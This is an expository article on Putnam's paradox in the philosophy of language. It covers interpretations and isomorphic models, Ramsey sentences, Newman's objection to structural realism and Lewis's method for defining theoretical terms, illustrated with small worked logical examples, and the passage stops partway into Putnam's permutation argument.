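# Putnam's paradox and whether charitable interpretation can fix what a theory's predicates refer to

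## Theories, interpretations and the question of what fixes reference

Putnam's paradox is a problem in the philosophy of language about what connects words with the things they stand for. The word "cat" applies to cats, but a theory that uses the word can be true even if "cat" applies to something else, say cherries, as long as the theory's other words change their application to match. Requiring only that the theory be true therefore doesn't settle whether "cat" applies to cats or cherries, and the problem is to explain what does.

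The American philosopher Hilary Putnam pressed this question in a series of writings from 1976 to 1981, and used it to argue against a strong form of realism about the world. *Putnam's Paradox*, by the American philosopher David Lewis (1984), gave the problem its name. Lewis treated Putnam's argument as a paradox, meaning that its conclusion is incredible, so something in the argument must be wrong and the task is to find out what. He thought the logic the dispute needs "pretty trivial", and the philosopher Tim Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, likewise insists that it rests on elementary considerations, despite its reputation for being technical. An example with two sentences and three objects illustrates most of what matters.

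### A theory of two sentences

A theory, as logicians use the word, is a set of sentences, here taken as a body of claims about the world. This one will do:

1. Nana is a cat.
2. Every cat chases something that is not a cat.

In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "is identical to", the theory looks like this, with $n$ for Nana, $C$ for "is a cat" and $H$ for "chases":

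$$Cn \qquad\qquad \forall x\,(Cx \rightarrow \exists y\,(Hxy \wedge \neg Cy))$$

The logical words keep their ordinary meaning throughout. (Lewis complains that Putnam never explains how those words got their reference, but holding them fixed can only help Putnam's opponents.) The remaining terms, the name "Nana" and the predicates "cat" and "chases", are nonlogical. A richer theory might also contain function symbols, such as "the mother of".

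An interpretation consists of a domain, the collection of things the theory is about, and an assignment. The assignment gives each name one thing in the domain, a predicate like "cat" a set of things, and a predicate like "chases", which relates two things, a set of ordered pairs. A predicate's set is called its extension. Any set drawn from the domain is allowed, however little its members have in common.

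Let the domain consist of Nana, a mouse and a cherry, and let the interpretation $M$ assign Nana to "Nana", the set {Nana} to "cat", and the set {⟨Nana, the mouse⟩} to "chases".

Truth in an interpretation builds up from the simplest sentences. A predicate followed by names makes a true sentence exactly when the things named, in that order, belong to the predicate's extension. "Nana is a cat" is therefore true in $M$, because Nana belongs to {Nana}. A sentence beginning with "not" is true when the rest of it is not true, an "and" sentence is true when both its parts are true, and an "every" sentence is true when the condition it states holds of each thing in the domain. For sentence 2 to be true, each member of the extension of "cat" must come first in some pair belonging to "chases" whose second member lies outside the extension of "cat". Nana is the only member, and the pair ⟨Nana, the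 mouse⟩ meets this condition. Both sentences are true in $M$, so logicians call $M$ a model of the theory.

Many interpretations are not models. If we add the mouse to the extension of "cat" alongside Nana and change nothing else, sentence 2 is false, because the mouse chases nothing. With these three objects there are 3 possible bearers for the name, 8 possible extensions for "cat" and 512 for "chases", which makes 12,288 interpretations. Both sentences are true in 1,920 of them, so the theory excludes most interpretations but still has many models. "Cat" applies to one thing in 1,152 of these models and to two things in the other 768. It cannot apply to all three, because that would leave no non-cat to chase.

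### Isomorphic copies

Some of those 1,920 models can be produced mechanically from $M$ by permuting its objects. For example, replacing Nana with the cherry, the cherry with the mouse and the mouse with Nana throughout the assignment gives a model we can call $M^*$.

| Term | In $M$ | In $M^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | the cherry |
| "cat" | {Nana} | {the cherry} |
| "chases" | {⟨Nana, the mouse⟩} | {⟨the cherry, Nana⟩} |

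Sentence 1 is true in $M^*$ because the cherry belongs to {the cherry}. Sentence 2 is also true, because the cherry is the only thing in the extension of "cat", the only pair in the extension of "chases" is ⟨the cherry, Nana⟩, and Nana is not in {the cherry}. In $M^*$ the word "chases" has nothing to do with chasing, so it does not matter that cherries chase nothing. The theory is therefore true in $M^*$ even though "cat" does not apply to the one real cat in the domain. Button pictures the recipe as shuffling objects around underneath labels that stay where they are.

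In general, let $M$ be any interpretation with domain $D$, and let $\pi$ be a one-to-one correspondence between $D$ and a set $D'$. The isomorphic copy of $M$ under $\pi$ has domain $D'$. A name that stands for $a$ in $M$ stands for $\pi(a)$ in the copy, and a predicate applies to $\pi(a_1), \dots, \pi(a_k)$ in the copy exactly when it applies to $a_1, \dots, a_k$ in $M$.

An interpretation $M$ and its isomorphic copy make exactly the same sentences true. To cover sentences containing "every", the proof establishes a slightly stronger result, that any condition the language can express holds of given things in $M$ exactly when it holds of their partners in the copy.

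- For a condition consisting of a single predicate, this is just the definition of the copy.
- For identity, $a$ is $b$ exactly when $\pi(a)$ is $\pi(b)$, since no two things share a partner.
- If the claim holds for two conditions, it holds for the negation of either and for their conjunction, because the truth of these depends only on the truth of the parts.
- A condition holds of everything in $D$ exactly when it holds of every partner, and the partners are all there is in $D'$. That takes care of "every", and "some" is only "not every … not".

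A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it is true in both interpretations or in neither. Function symbols need one more clause of the same kind.

The proof doesn't depend on what the objects are like. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman (1928) illustrates this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. In his example, a dot on paper represents each person in a random collection, and a line joins two dots whenever the two people are acquainted. The dots and lines have the same structure as the people and their acquaintanceships, although a dot is nothing like a person. Newman used the point to argue that someone who knows only the world's structure knows hardly more than how many things there are in it.

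Since $D'$ may be any set of the right size, the copy can contain none of the original objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives a small theory about which of three sprinters are Jamaican, and a model of it in the numbers 3, 4 and 5, where "is Jamaican" applies to the odd ones. Nana's theory also has a copy in the numbers 1, 2 and 3, where "Nana" names 1, "cat" applies only to 1, and "chases" holds only of the pair ⟨1, 2⟩.

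Three objects can be matched with themselves in six ways, so $M$ has five copies over its own domain besides itself. The other 1,914 models are not copies of $M$, and adding sentences to the theory can remove them. For example, "There is exactly one cat" removes the 768 models in which "cat" applies to two things, and enough sentences of that kind, all true in $M$, would remove the rest. They would not remove any of the five copies, because every sentence in this vocabulary that is true in $M$ is also true in its copies.

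### Truth in the correct interpretation

When we call a theory true, we mean more than that it is true in an interpretation like $M^*$. Suppose that Nana never chased anything. Then, with the words understood in the ordinary way, the extension of "chases" among these three objects is empty, and sentence 2 is false. But the theory still has just as many models over the cat, the mouse and the cherry. A consistent theory can be true in some interpretation almost whatever the world is like, provided there are enough things. To be true without qualification, a theory has to be true in the correct interpretation, the one that assigns to its words what they really stand for.

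Philosophers usually speak here of the "intended" interpretation. The word is a little awkward because they disagree about whether anyone's intentions could single out an interpretation. Putnam accepts the distinction between intended and unintended interpretations. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, equates "true" with "true in the intended interpretation", or in all the intended ones if there are several. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, wrote "TRUE(SAT)" for truth relative to SAT, an assignment he had constructed to make a theory true, and then asked what could show SAT to be the wrong one.

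Putnam is asking what makes it correct to say that "Nana" refers to Nana and "cat" applies to cats. Any speaker of English can tell us that they do, but repeating it doesn't answer his question. A definition of reference in the style of the logician Alfred Tarski amounts to a list of pairs, with "cow" next to the set of cows. Putnam credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the objection that such a list presupposes that "cow" refers without explaining how. The sentence "'Cow' refers to cows" is also true in all the rival interpretations of a language that contains it, since the interpretation of "refers" changes along with that of the other words.

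An explanation would have to cite something about speakers and their surroundings. Lewis's earlier work contains an example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)*, he based his account of what it is for a group of people to use a language on an account of what it is for them to adopt a convention. In the 1984 paper he separates what words refer to from "the prior question of how it is to be settled what we refer to". He would have preferred to begin with thoughts and explain words through them, but he discussed the matter in terms of language because Putnam had. He doubted that beginning with thoughts would solve anything, since thoughts also have to be about one thing rather than another.

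A natural first answer is charity, the principle that the correct interpretation is one on which the people who use the words are mostly right, or at least reasonable. In the argument that Lewis attributes to Putnam, the only constraint on reference is of this kind, namely "our intention to refer in such a way that we come out right".

### What Putnam meant by metaphysical realism

Metaphysical realism is usually defined as a claim about the world alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) defines it as the thesis that the world is as it is independently of how anyone takes it to be. Putnam's definition also involves truth. He asks his audience to imagine a theory that has every merit except, perhaps, truth. It is complete, consistent, simple, plausible and beautiful, and as far as anyone can tell it predicts every observation correctly. A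 metaphysical realist, in Putnam's sense, holds that even this theory might be false. Perhaps we are all brains in a vat, and a machine produces the experiences that support the theory.

Putnam says that for the metaphysical realist truth is "radically non-epistemic", meaning that no amount of verification, even in the ideal limit, guarantees it. Believing only that there is an ideal theory does not make someone a metaphysical realist, and Putnam calls this milder view Peircean realism, after the American philosopher Charles Peirce. In the 1980 paper he also sets aside the possibility that present-day science is false because it may yet make false predictions. The ideal theory makes no false predictions, by stipulation, but the metaphysical realist still says that it may be false "in reality".

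Many realists do not accept this as a description of their view. Some think truth is too thin a notion to define a view about the world, and others complain that Putnam's arguments threaten only a particular theory of truth. Lewis certainly thought that an ideal theory could be false, but he asked why that should define any form of realism. In a more accommodating reconstruction, Button gives Putnam's opponent, whom he calls the external realist, three principles: that the world consists largely of objects independent of minds, languages and theories; that truth involves a correspondence between words and those objects; and that even an ideal theory might be radically false. The notions above give each principle a fairly exact sense. The independent objects make up the domain, the correspondence is the correct interpretation, and an ideal theory is false if it is false under that interpretation,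 whatever other models it has. To argue that an ideal theory cannot be false, Putnam challenges the second principle by asking which of the many correspondences is the right one.

### The main texts

The logical point is much older than Putnam's use of it. Button finds permutation arguments, which reshuffle what words refer to, in work by Gottlob Frege from 1893 and Rudolf Carnap from 1928. Newman read his paper to the Cambridge Moral Science Club in December 1927, and it appeared in the journal *Mind* the following April. The paper criticized Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Lewis says Newman anticipated Putnam's argument, apart from some mathematical detail.

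Putnam gave "Realism and Reason" as his presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association in Boston on 29 December 1976, and the association's *Proceedings and Addresses* published it in August 1977. On 29 December 1977 he gave another presidential address, "Models and Reality", to the Association for Symbolic Logic in Washington, D.C., which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in September 1980. Cambridge University Press published his book *Reason, Truth and History*, which contains the cats and cherries example, in 1981. Lewis replied twice in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. The last section of "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) deals with the problem as it arises for thought, and "Putnam's Paradox" (September 1984) deals with it for language.

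Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that our words have no determinate reference, and he blamed the metaphysical realist's picture for leading to that conclusion. Button is emphatic about this, although readers have often taken Putnam to accept the conclusion. Putnam later changed his mind about the picture. In a 2015 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he grants that a theory can be ideal as far as anyone can tell and still be false, and adds that "Realism and Reason" was wrong.

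## Ramsey sentences and what remains when every term is quantified out

Since a theory cannot single out its correct interpretation from the isomorphic copies, one response is to claim only that the theory is true under some interpretation over the things that actually exist. A Ramsey sentence expresses this weaker claim for some or all of a theory's nonlogical terms. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the construction in "Theories", written in 1929, and later philosophers hoped that it would isolate the part of a scientific theory that we can know. How much is left depends on which terms keep their interpretation, and almost nothing is left if none of them do.

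### Building a Ramsey sentence

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, illustrate the construction with the law that any two bodies with opposite electrical charges attract each other. With $P$ for "is positively charged", $N$ for "is negatively charged" and $A$ for "attracts", the law is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,((Px \wedge Ny) \rightarrow Axy)$$

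Suppose we think we understand "attracts", because we can watch bodies move together, but regard the two charge predicates as theoretical terms, which describe matters beyond observation. To ramsify them, as philosophers say, we first put variables in their places:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,((Xx \wedge Yy) \rightarrow Axy)$$

This is neither true nor false, because nothing settles what $X$ and $Y$ stand for. The last step is to put a quantifier at the front for each new variable:

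$$\exists X\,\exists Y\,\forall x\,\forall y\,((Xx \wedge Yy) \rightarrow Axy)$$

In words, there are sets $X$ and $Y$ such that every member of $X$ attracts every member of $Y$. The small letters range over things and the capitals over sets of things, which makes this a sentence of second-order logic. If we ramsify "attracts" as well, a third variable $Z$ takes its place and ranges over sets of ordered pairs:

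$$\exists X\,\exists Y\,\exists Z\,\forall x\,\forall y\,((Xx \wedge Yy) \rightarrow Zxy)$$

The sentence no longer mentions charge or attraction, and it has no content left because it is true whatever exists. If $X$ is the empty set, it has no members that could violate the law. The same argument works when "attracts" keeps its meaning, so a single law of this form loses all its content even if only charge is quantified out.

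Whole theories do a little better, because their axioms constrain one another. The recipe that Neil Dewar (2017) gives in *Ramsey equivalence* is to join all the axioms with "and", replace each chosen predicate by the same variable wherever it occurs, and prefix the quantifiers. If charge figures in ten laws, a single set then has to do the job in all ten. (A theory with infinitely many axioms needs an infinitely long sentence, so most authors assume that there are finitely many.) An ordinary variable replaces a name. For the two-sentence theory about Nana the cat, the total Ramsey sentence, with every nonlogical term replaced, is

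$$\exists x\,\exists X\,\exists Y\,(Xx \wedge \forall y\,(Xy \rightarrow \exists z\,(Yyz \wedge \neg Xz)))$$

The Ramsey sentence is true wherever there are at least two things, because we can put one of them into $X$, leave the other out, and let $Y$ contain the pair of them. It is false in a world with only one thing, because $X$ must have a member and there must be something outside it. Once every term is quantified out, the original claim about Nana, cats and chasing is reduced to the claim that there are at least two things.

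### Theoretical terms without definitions

The construction appealed to empiricists because it seemed to solve a problem about words like "electron". If all our understanding comes from experience, and nobody experiences electrons, it is unclear how we understand the word. In 1914 Bertrand Russell hoped to define all such terms explicitly, in terms of sensations and the relations between them. A Ramsey sentence needs no such definitions, and it preserves the theory's predictions. Jeffrey Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proves that a theory and its Ramsey sentence entail the same sentences in the vocabulary that keeps its meaning.

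By the time of *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell had given up the definitions. He now held that we are directly acquainted with our own percepts but know only the structure of their external causes. For example, when we hear notes of different pitch, we may assume that the stimuli form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but we don't know what that respect is. Newman compared this to what a blind man could learn about a picture from someone's description. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1989), Demopoulos and Friedman interpret Russell as prepared, in effect, to accept the Ramsey sentence, with perceptual terms retained, as the proper statement of our scientific knowledge.

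Rudolf Carnap went further in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). He thought that the content of experience is private and differs between people, so only its structure can be communicated and only structure can be objective. He therefore wanted to describe each object of science in purely logical terms, replacing all nonlogical vocabulary with variables. In the 1950s he returned to the milder form of Ramsey's device, which keeps observational terms.

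A more recent motive comes from the history of science. Many successful theories turned out to be wrong about what the world contains, which makes it risky to believe everything in the current ones. John Worrall argued in 1989 that structure nevertheless carries over from one theory to its successor, and he later endorsed the Ramsey sentence as the way to state that structure. This position, called structural realism, is supposed to lie between believing a theory outright and believing only that it gets the observations right.

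### Newman's theorem

Newman's objection to Russell was that any collection of things has any structure we like, "provided there are the right number of them". To apply this to theories, let $T$ be a consistent first-order theory, let $W$ be the set of all things, and let the second-order variables range over every set of things, every set of pairs, and so on. Then the total Ramsey sentence of $T$ is true exactly when $T$ has a model with as many things as $W$.

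*Proof.* Suppose the Ramsey sentence is true. Then some things in $W$, and some sets of things or of pairs of things in $W$, satisfy the condition after the quantifiers. Assigning each of these to the term its variable replaced gives an interpretation with domain $W$ in which $T$ is true, so $T$ has a model of the required size.

Now suppose that $T$ has a model $M$ whose domain $D$ has as many members as $W$. To have as many members is to stand in a one-to-one correspondence, so let $\pi$ be a correspondence between $D$ and $W$. The isomorphic copy of $M$ under $\pi$ has domain $W$, and $T$ is true in the copy because $T$ is true in $M$. The extensions that the copy assigns are sets of things, or of pairs, drawn from $W$. They are therefore among the values of the variables, and they make the Ramsey sentence true. ∎

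The "right number" varies with the theory. For Nana's theory it is any number from two up. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a first-order theory with a countable vocabulary that has any infinite model has models of every infinite size. So if the world is infinite, the total Ramsey sentence of every such theory is true, even if the theory is bad physics.

Newman's formulation concerns structures. In one version, only part of the world has to have the structure, so the world needs at least as many things as the structure contains. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (2009) applies this to the claim that the world instantiates Minkowski spacetime, the four-dimensional spacetime of special relativity. If "instantiates" means only that some relations on some of the world's things have the same structure, the claim amounts to there being at least $2^{\aleph_0}$ things, as many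 as there are real numbers.

As Demopoulos and Friedman point out, Newman's problem arises after we have settled that the domain consists of physical events, because there are still too many relations among those events. The problem is therefore not a complaint about abstract objects, which Russell had already considered. He knew that a theory of geometry is also true of triples of numbers, and he dismissed that interpretation because it has no connection with our percepts.

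Newman tested Russell's view on the question of whether matter consists of atoms, which he took to be a question about structure. He explained it with the London Underground, whose plan is easiest to grasp if one first draws each station separately and then draws a map with every station as a dot. Physicists had to find out whether matter is clustered in this way. But if the claim is only that some relation among events has a clustered structure, one could answer it by counting the events.

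Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928. According to Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Russell conceded in the letter that it was wrong to say that we can know only the structure of the physical world. The concession may be less straightforward than it looks, since Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed text.

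### Four objects

A theory can be very demanding and still leave nothing behind except a number. Take a theory with one ordinary predicate, $K$, and one relational predicate, $R$. Its axioms are that exactly two things are $K$, and that $R$ pairs the $K$s one-to-one with the non-$K$s and relates nothing else:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,(x \neq y \wedge \forall z\,(Kz \leftrightarrow (z = x \vee z = y)))$$
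$$\forall x\,\forall y\,(Rxy \rightarrow (Kx \wedge \neg Ky))$$
$$\forall x\,(Kx \rightarrow \exists! y\,Rxy) \qquad \forall y\,(\neg Ky \rightarrow \exists! x\,Rxy)$$

Here $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one". Let the domain contain four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. $K$ has $2^4 = 16$ possible extensions, and $R$ has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, because each of the sixteen ordered pairs can be included or left out. That makes 1,048,576 interpretations. To satisfy the axioms, we have to choose two of the four objects as the $K$s (six ways) and then match them with the other two (two ways). So the theory is true in only 12 interpretations, about one in 87,000.

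All 12 are isomorphic copies of one another, so the theory describes its structure completely.

The theory has models only on four objects. On five, for example, two $K$s cannot be paired one-to-one with three non-$K$s. The total Ramsey sentence, $\exists X\,\exists Y(\dots)$ with $X$ for $K$ and $Y$ for $R$, is therefore true in every world with exactly four things and false in every other. It is equivalent to "There are exactly four things", which contains only logical words.

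Suppose we add the word "red" to the vocabulary with its ordinary meaning, along with the axiom that every $K$ is red. Suppose also that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are red and $d$ is not. The two $K$s must now come from the three red objects, which leaves three choices instead of six. Each choice still allows two matchings, so six of the 12 interpretations remain. If we ramsify $K$ and $R$ but not "red", the resulting sentence is true exactly when there are four things and at least two of them are red. We could check this by looking, and it could be false even if there are four things.

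### Keeping the observational terms

Newman's paper attracted little attention until 1985, when Demopoulos and Friedman applied its argument to Ramsey sentences that retain observational terms. They claimed that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory alone, provided there are enough things. If so, ramsification "threatens to turn the empirical claims of science into mere mathematical truths".

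Ketland worked out what exactly is provable. He divides the world into observable things, such as chairs and voltmeter needles, and unobservable ones, such as particles. The retained predicates apply only to observable things. The predicates to be ramsified either relate unobservable things to one another or relate them to observable things. His theorem is that the Ramsey sentence of $T$ is true exactly when $T$ has a model that meets two conditions:

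- the observable part of the model is an isomorphic copy of the actual observable world;
- the model contains as many unobservable things as there really are.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, the actual world together with the sets that satisfy it is such a model. Conversely, suppose there is such a model $M$. Let $\varphi$ match its observable things with the actual ones in a way that preserves the retained predicates, and let $\psi$ match its unobservable things with the actual ones in any way. For each theoretical relation in $M$, define a new relation that holds between $\psi(y)$ and $\psi(y')$ exactly when the original holds between the unobservables $y$ and $y'$, and between $\varphi(x)$ and $\psi(y)$ exactly when the original holds between the observable $x$ and the unobservable $y$. The result is an isomorphic copy of $M$ whose objects are the actual ones and whose retained predicates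 have their actual extensions. $T$ is true in this copy, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

Because the matching $\psi$ is arbitrary, the sentence carries no information about unobservable things except how many there are. According to Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, one of the main rivals of scientific realism, accepting a theory involves believing only that it has a model into which all the observable phenomena fit. The structural realist who believes the Ramsey sentence believes hardly anything more than this. In the later paper *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland corrects Worrall, who had described the objection as reducing every Ramsey sentence to a count of objects. That description is correct only when no nonlogical term remains, as the example with the red objects illustrates.

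Demopoulos and Friedman's own wording turns out to be slightly wrong. A theory can have nothing but true observational consequences and still have a false Ramsey sentence. Ketland, in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, gives a neat example that he found in a 1978 paper by Johan van Benthem. Pretend that the natural numbers are the observable things, and that "zero" and "successor" are the observational terms. Let the theory contain every first-order truth about zero and successor, and add three axioms for a theoretical predicate $F$:

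$$F(0) \qquad \forall x\,(Fx \rightarrow F(Sx)) \qquad \exists x\,\neg Fx$$

The theory is consistent. It has a model in which the ordinary numbers come first, followed by a separate chain of extra objects that runs on without end in both directions, and $F$ applies to the ordinary numbers only. First-order sentences about zero and successor cannot detect the extra chain. The observational consequences are all true, because the theory already includes the whole truth about zero and successor and could not consistently entail anything more in those terms. But the Ramsey sentence requires a set of actual numbers that contains 0, contains the successor of each of its members, and leaves some number out. No such set exists, since we reach every natural number from 0 in finitely many steps. (This theory has infinitely many axioms. Ketland adds a further predicate to get an equivalent case with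 finitely many.)

So having only true observational consequences is a weaker condition than having a model whose observable part matches the world, and the theorem needs the stronger condition. The difference matters little in practice. If there are finitely many observable things and observational predicates, one long first-order sentence describes their arrangement completely. A first-order theory with no matching model would entail the negation of that sentence, and so would have a false observational consequence. Ketland suspects that a real counterexample would require infinitely many observable things.

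The division between observational and theoretical terms is a more serious weakness, as Ketland openly acknowledges. My thumb is part of my hand, blood cells are part of my thumb, and molecules are part of blood cells. If "part of" is an observational term, it evidently applies to unobservable things too. Ketland's theorem requires him to split the relation into three, one for each combination of observable and unobservable things. If we leave the relation whole and don't quantify it out, the Ramsey sentence can have consequences about how unobservable things are put together, and its truth then requires more than a constructive empiricist believes. Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, denies that a defensible realism about Ramsey sentences is committed to the premises of the collapse argument. This seems the most promising place to resist the argument,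 although the resistance works by letting more words keep their reference.

### Restricting the relations

The proof of Newman's theorem relies on the variables ranging over every set. The obvious reply is that most sets are gerrymandered, and that a scientific theory is only about real or natural properties. In the four-object example, suppose that the only natural properties belong to everything, to nothing, or to $a$ alone. Then no natural property belongs to exactly two things, so the restriction restores content to the Ramsey sentence, which is now false even though there are four objects.

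Newman anticipated that Russell might reply by insisting on relations that are not fictitious. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it holds between. His example links one object, $a$, with each of three others, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, by listing the pairs. Newman thought that excluding such relations would not help. If we already know one structure that the world has, we can draw a map of it and name each event after its place on the map. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then links $a$ with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and nothing else, and it is more than a list. To exclude this trivial relation, Russell would have to say that only important relations count. Newman could see no criterion of importance for relations about which we know nothing except where they hold, and he thought it absurd to treat importance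 as a basic feature of the world.

David Lewis did not find this absurd, and later defended an objective ranking of properties by naturalness. Philosophers of science usually object more narrowly that a structural realist cannot use such a ranking. Stathis Psillos argues that anyone who specifies which relations are natural already knows something beyond structure. Dewar is unpersuaded, and sets the objection aside to ask what would follow if structural realists were granted the restriction to natural relations.

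His argument runs through a test of equivalence. If a Ramsey sentence captures a theory's whole structural content, two theories have the same structural content exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. Consider the theory that something is $F$ and the theory that something is not $G$, where both predicates are theoretical. We can translate either theory into the other by reading "$F$" as "not $G$", so a structural realist, who wants structure to survive a change of vocabulary, should count them as equivalent. Their Ramsey sentences are

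$$\exists X\,\exists x\,Xx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists X\,\exists x\,\neg Xx$$

In a world whose only natural property belongs to everything, the sentence on the left is true and the one on the right is false. So the restriction can give different truth values to theories that differ only in wording.

We could repair this by requiring that any property definable from the available properties also be available as a value. "Not $G$" is then available whenever "$G$" is. But the test now counts too many theories as equivalent. For example, it equates the trivial theory that everything is either $P$ or not $P$ with the non-trivial theory that every $Q$ is $R$, because both Ramsey sentences are logical truths. The Ramsey sentence of the second theory is $\exists X\,\exists Y\,\forall x\,(Xx \rightarrow Yx)$, which is true in every world since $X$ and $Y$ can be the same set. Dewar argues that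 adjusting the requirement further is unlikely to help, because a looser requirement brings back cases like $F$ and $G$, while a stricter one makes still more theories equivalent.

The restriction may also exclude no sets. If each thing differs from every other in some describable way, and definitions can be as long as we like, we can define any set by joining descriptions of its members with "or". Newman's theorem then applies again. Some sets remain undefinable only in a world with symmetries, where some things have exactly the same description.

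Dewar's examples count against identifying structural content with a Ramsey sentence. They don't make the restricted sentence trivial, though, and a realist with no special attachment to structure might accept the verdict on $F$ and $G$. For that realist, the two theories make different claims about the world, because the theory that uses "$F$" treats $F$ as a natural property and the other treats the complement of $F$ as one.

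Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi avoid appealing to naturalness because scientists sometimes discover that a property they thought fundamental is really a mixture of several, which would make a Ramsey sentence about natural properties false. In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (2006), they prefer to add expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language, so that the theory requires lawful connections between properties, not just coinciding extensions. In *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (2010), Yudell replies that this proposal works only if we assume natural properties.

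### Structure of a given relation

Another defence is that Newman misunderstood what structural knowledge is. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two things Russell might have meant. If our knowledge amounts to a theory with all its nonlogical symbols quantified out, we know only how many things there are. But our knowledge may instead single out a structure up to isomorphism, in which case we would know how things are related without knowing which thing is which, and that is far from trivial.

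Suppose the four objects are people and the relation is admiration. Someone who learns that admiration among these four has the structure of $R$ can rule out 65,524 of its 65,536 possible extensions, even without knowing who admires whom. They would rule out nothing if they learned only that some relation among the four has that structure.

Newman would have agreed. He wrote that the only important statements about structure concern the structure set up by "a given, definite, relation", and he recommended that Russell admit direct knowledge of at least one such relation, which he called causal proximity. Lutz's more generous reading therefore leaves open what makes the relation given. Newman warned that his proposal has a drawback, because we first meet causal proximity in pairs of percepts and would somehow have to extend the notion to the insides of atoms. If Russell allows direct knowledge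 of one relation in the external world, a critic can also ask why he doesn't allow more.

Votsis defends Russell without any such amendment. He grants that set theory guarantees a relation with whatever structure we choose, but argues that discovering a structure can still be informative. Arithmetic guarantees that 133 and 123 make 256, yet someone who counts two heaps of 133 and 123 objects and gets 256 has learned something about the heaps. In the same way, scientists find a structure among observable things and infer, on Russell's assumption that causes mirror their effects, that the unobservable causes share it. Votsis adds that it is a myth that we could ever pick out a unique relation behind the structure.

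The analogy is partly fair, but the person counting knows which heaps the number belongs to. Votsis's structural realist says that one of the many systems with the structure "represents the physical system under consideration". If "represents" has a fixed meaning there, the claim is informative because a nonlogical term has kept its reference. If we ramsify that term too, we are left with the claim that some correspondence exists between the structure and the world, and Newman's theorem applies again.

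### Lewis's unique realiser

In "How to Define Theoretical Terms" (1970), David Lewis used Ramsey's device for a different purpose, to let a theory give its new terms a reference. He divided the vocabulary into the terms the theory introduces and the terms we already understood. The old terms need not be observational and may come from earlier science. To keep the logic simple, Lewis turned new predicates into names, so that "$x$ is $F$" becomes "$x$ has $F$-hood", with "has" among the old terms. He then replaced the new names with variables, as Ramsey had.

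Things that satisfy the resulting condition are a realisation of the theory. A Ramsey sentence requires at least one. Lewis required exactly one, and let the new terms name whatever occupies the corresponding places in it:

$$\tau = \text{the } x \text{ such that } T[x]$$

Here $T[x]$ is the theory with $x$ in place of its new term $\tau$. A theory with several new terms defines them all at once. If the theory has no realisation, or more than one, the new terms name nothing. Ketland remarks that this makes a Lewis sentence stronger than a Ramsey sentence. Philosophers later used the same method to define mental terms by their causal roles.

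Requiring a unique realisation would rule out multiple interpretations, but with no old terms and no restriction on sets, this requirement is almost always unmet. Permuting the things in the world turns any realisation into an isomorphic one, and at least one permutation produces a different realisation unless they all leave every extension unchanged. The only sets that every permutation leaves unchanged are the empty set and the set of everything, so no theory that divides the world into $K$s and non-$K$s has a unique realisation. In the four-object example, there are 12 realisations.

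Old terms reduce the number of realisations because a permutation has to preserve their extensions. Retaining "red" in that example brought the number down to six. Suppose we also understand "round" and "touches", that $a$ and $b$ are the only things both red and round, and that $a$ touches only $c$ while $b$ touches only $d$. If the theory includes the axioms that every $K$ is red and round and that $R$ relates only things that touch, then $K$ has to apply to $a$ and $b$, and $R$ has to pair $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$. The realisation is now unique, so Lewis's method assigns $K$ and $R$ their extensions.

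That uniqueness depends on how these particular objects happen to be arranged. By a theorem of the logician Evert Beth, a first-order theory could guarantee it in every possible arrangement only if the new predicates were explicitly definable from the old ones. Dewar gives a toy case in which red things are exactly those made of "scarlatineal" particles and blue things exactly those made of "azurean" ones. Ramsifying the two particle predicates loses nothing, but only because they were other words for "red" and "blue". If the old terms are all observational, guaranteeing uniqueness means returning to the explicit definitions that Russell had abandoned.

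Lewis's method works on one new theory at a time and relies on words that already refer. Putnam's argument applies when every nonlogical term is in question at once, which leaves no such words to rely on.

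## Putnam's argument that an ideal theory cannot be false

Putnam drew two conclusions from the abundance of models, and readers often confuse them. The first is that reference is radically indeterminate, so that even a complete list of the truths in our language would not settle whether "cat" applies to cats or to cherries. The second is that an ideal theory must be true. Button distinguishes the arguments by their starting points. An indeterminacy argument starts with one way of making a theory true and produces many more, while an infallibilism argument starts with an ideal theory and produces a way of making it true.

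Permuting objects is enough to show that reference is indeterminate, but it cannot show that any theory is true, because a theory that is false in the correct interpretation is also false in every isomorphic copy of that interpretation. To argue that an ideal theory cannot be false, Putnam needed a model of the theory that is not such a copy, and a reason to think that nothing rules it out as the correct interpretation.

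### The permutation argument

Suppose that $W$ is the correct interpretation of our language and that its domain contains everything. Let $\pi$ swap each cat with a different cherry and leave everything else fixed. The isomorphic copy of $W$ under $\pi$ has the same domain, but "cat" now applies to the swapped cherries, and "cherry" applies to the cats and to any cherries left over. The extensions of the other predicates change to match, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

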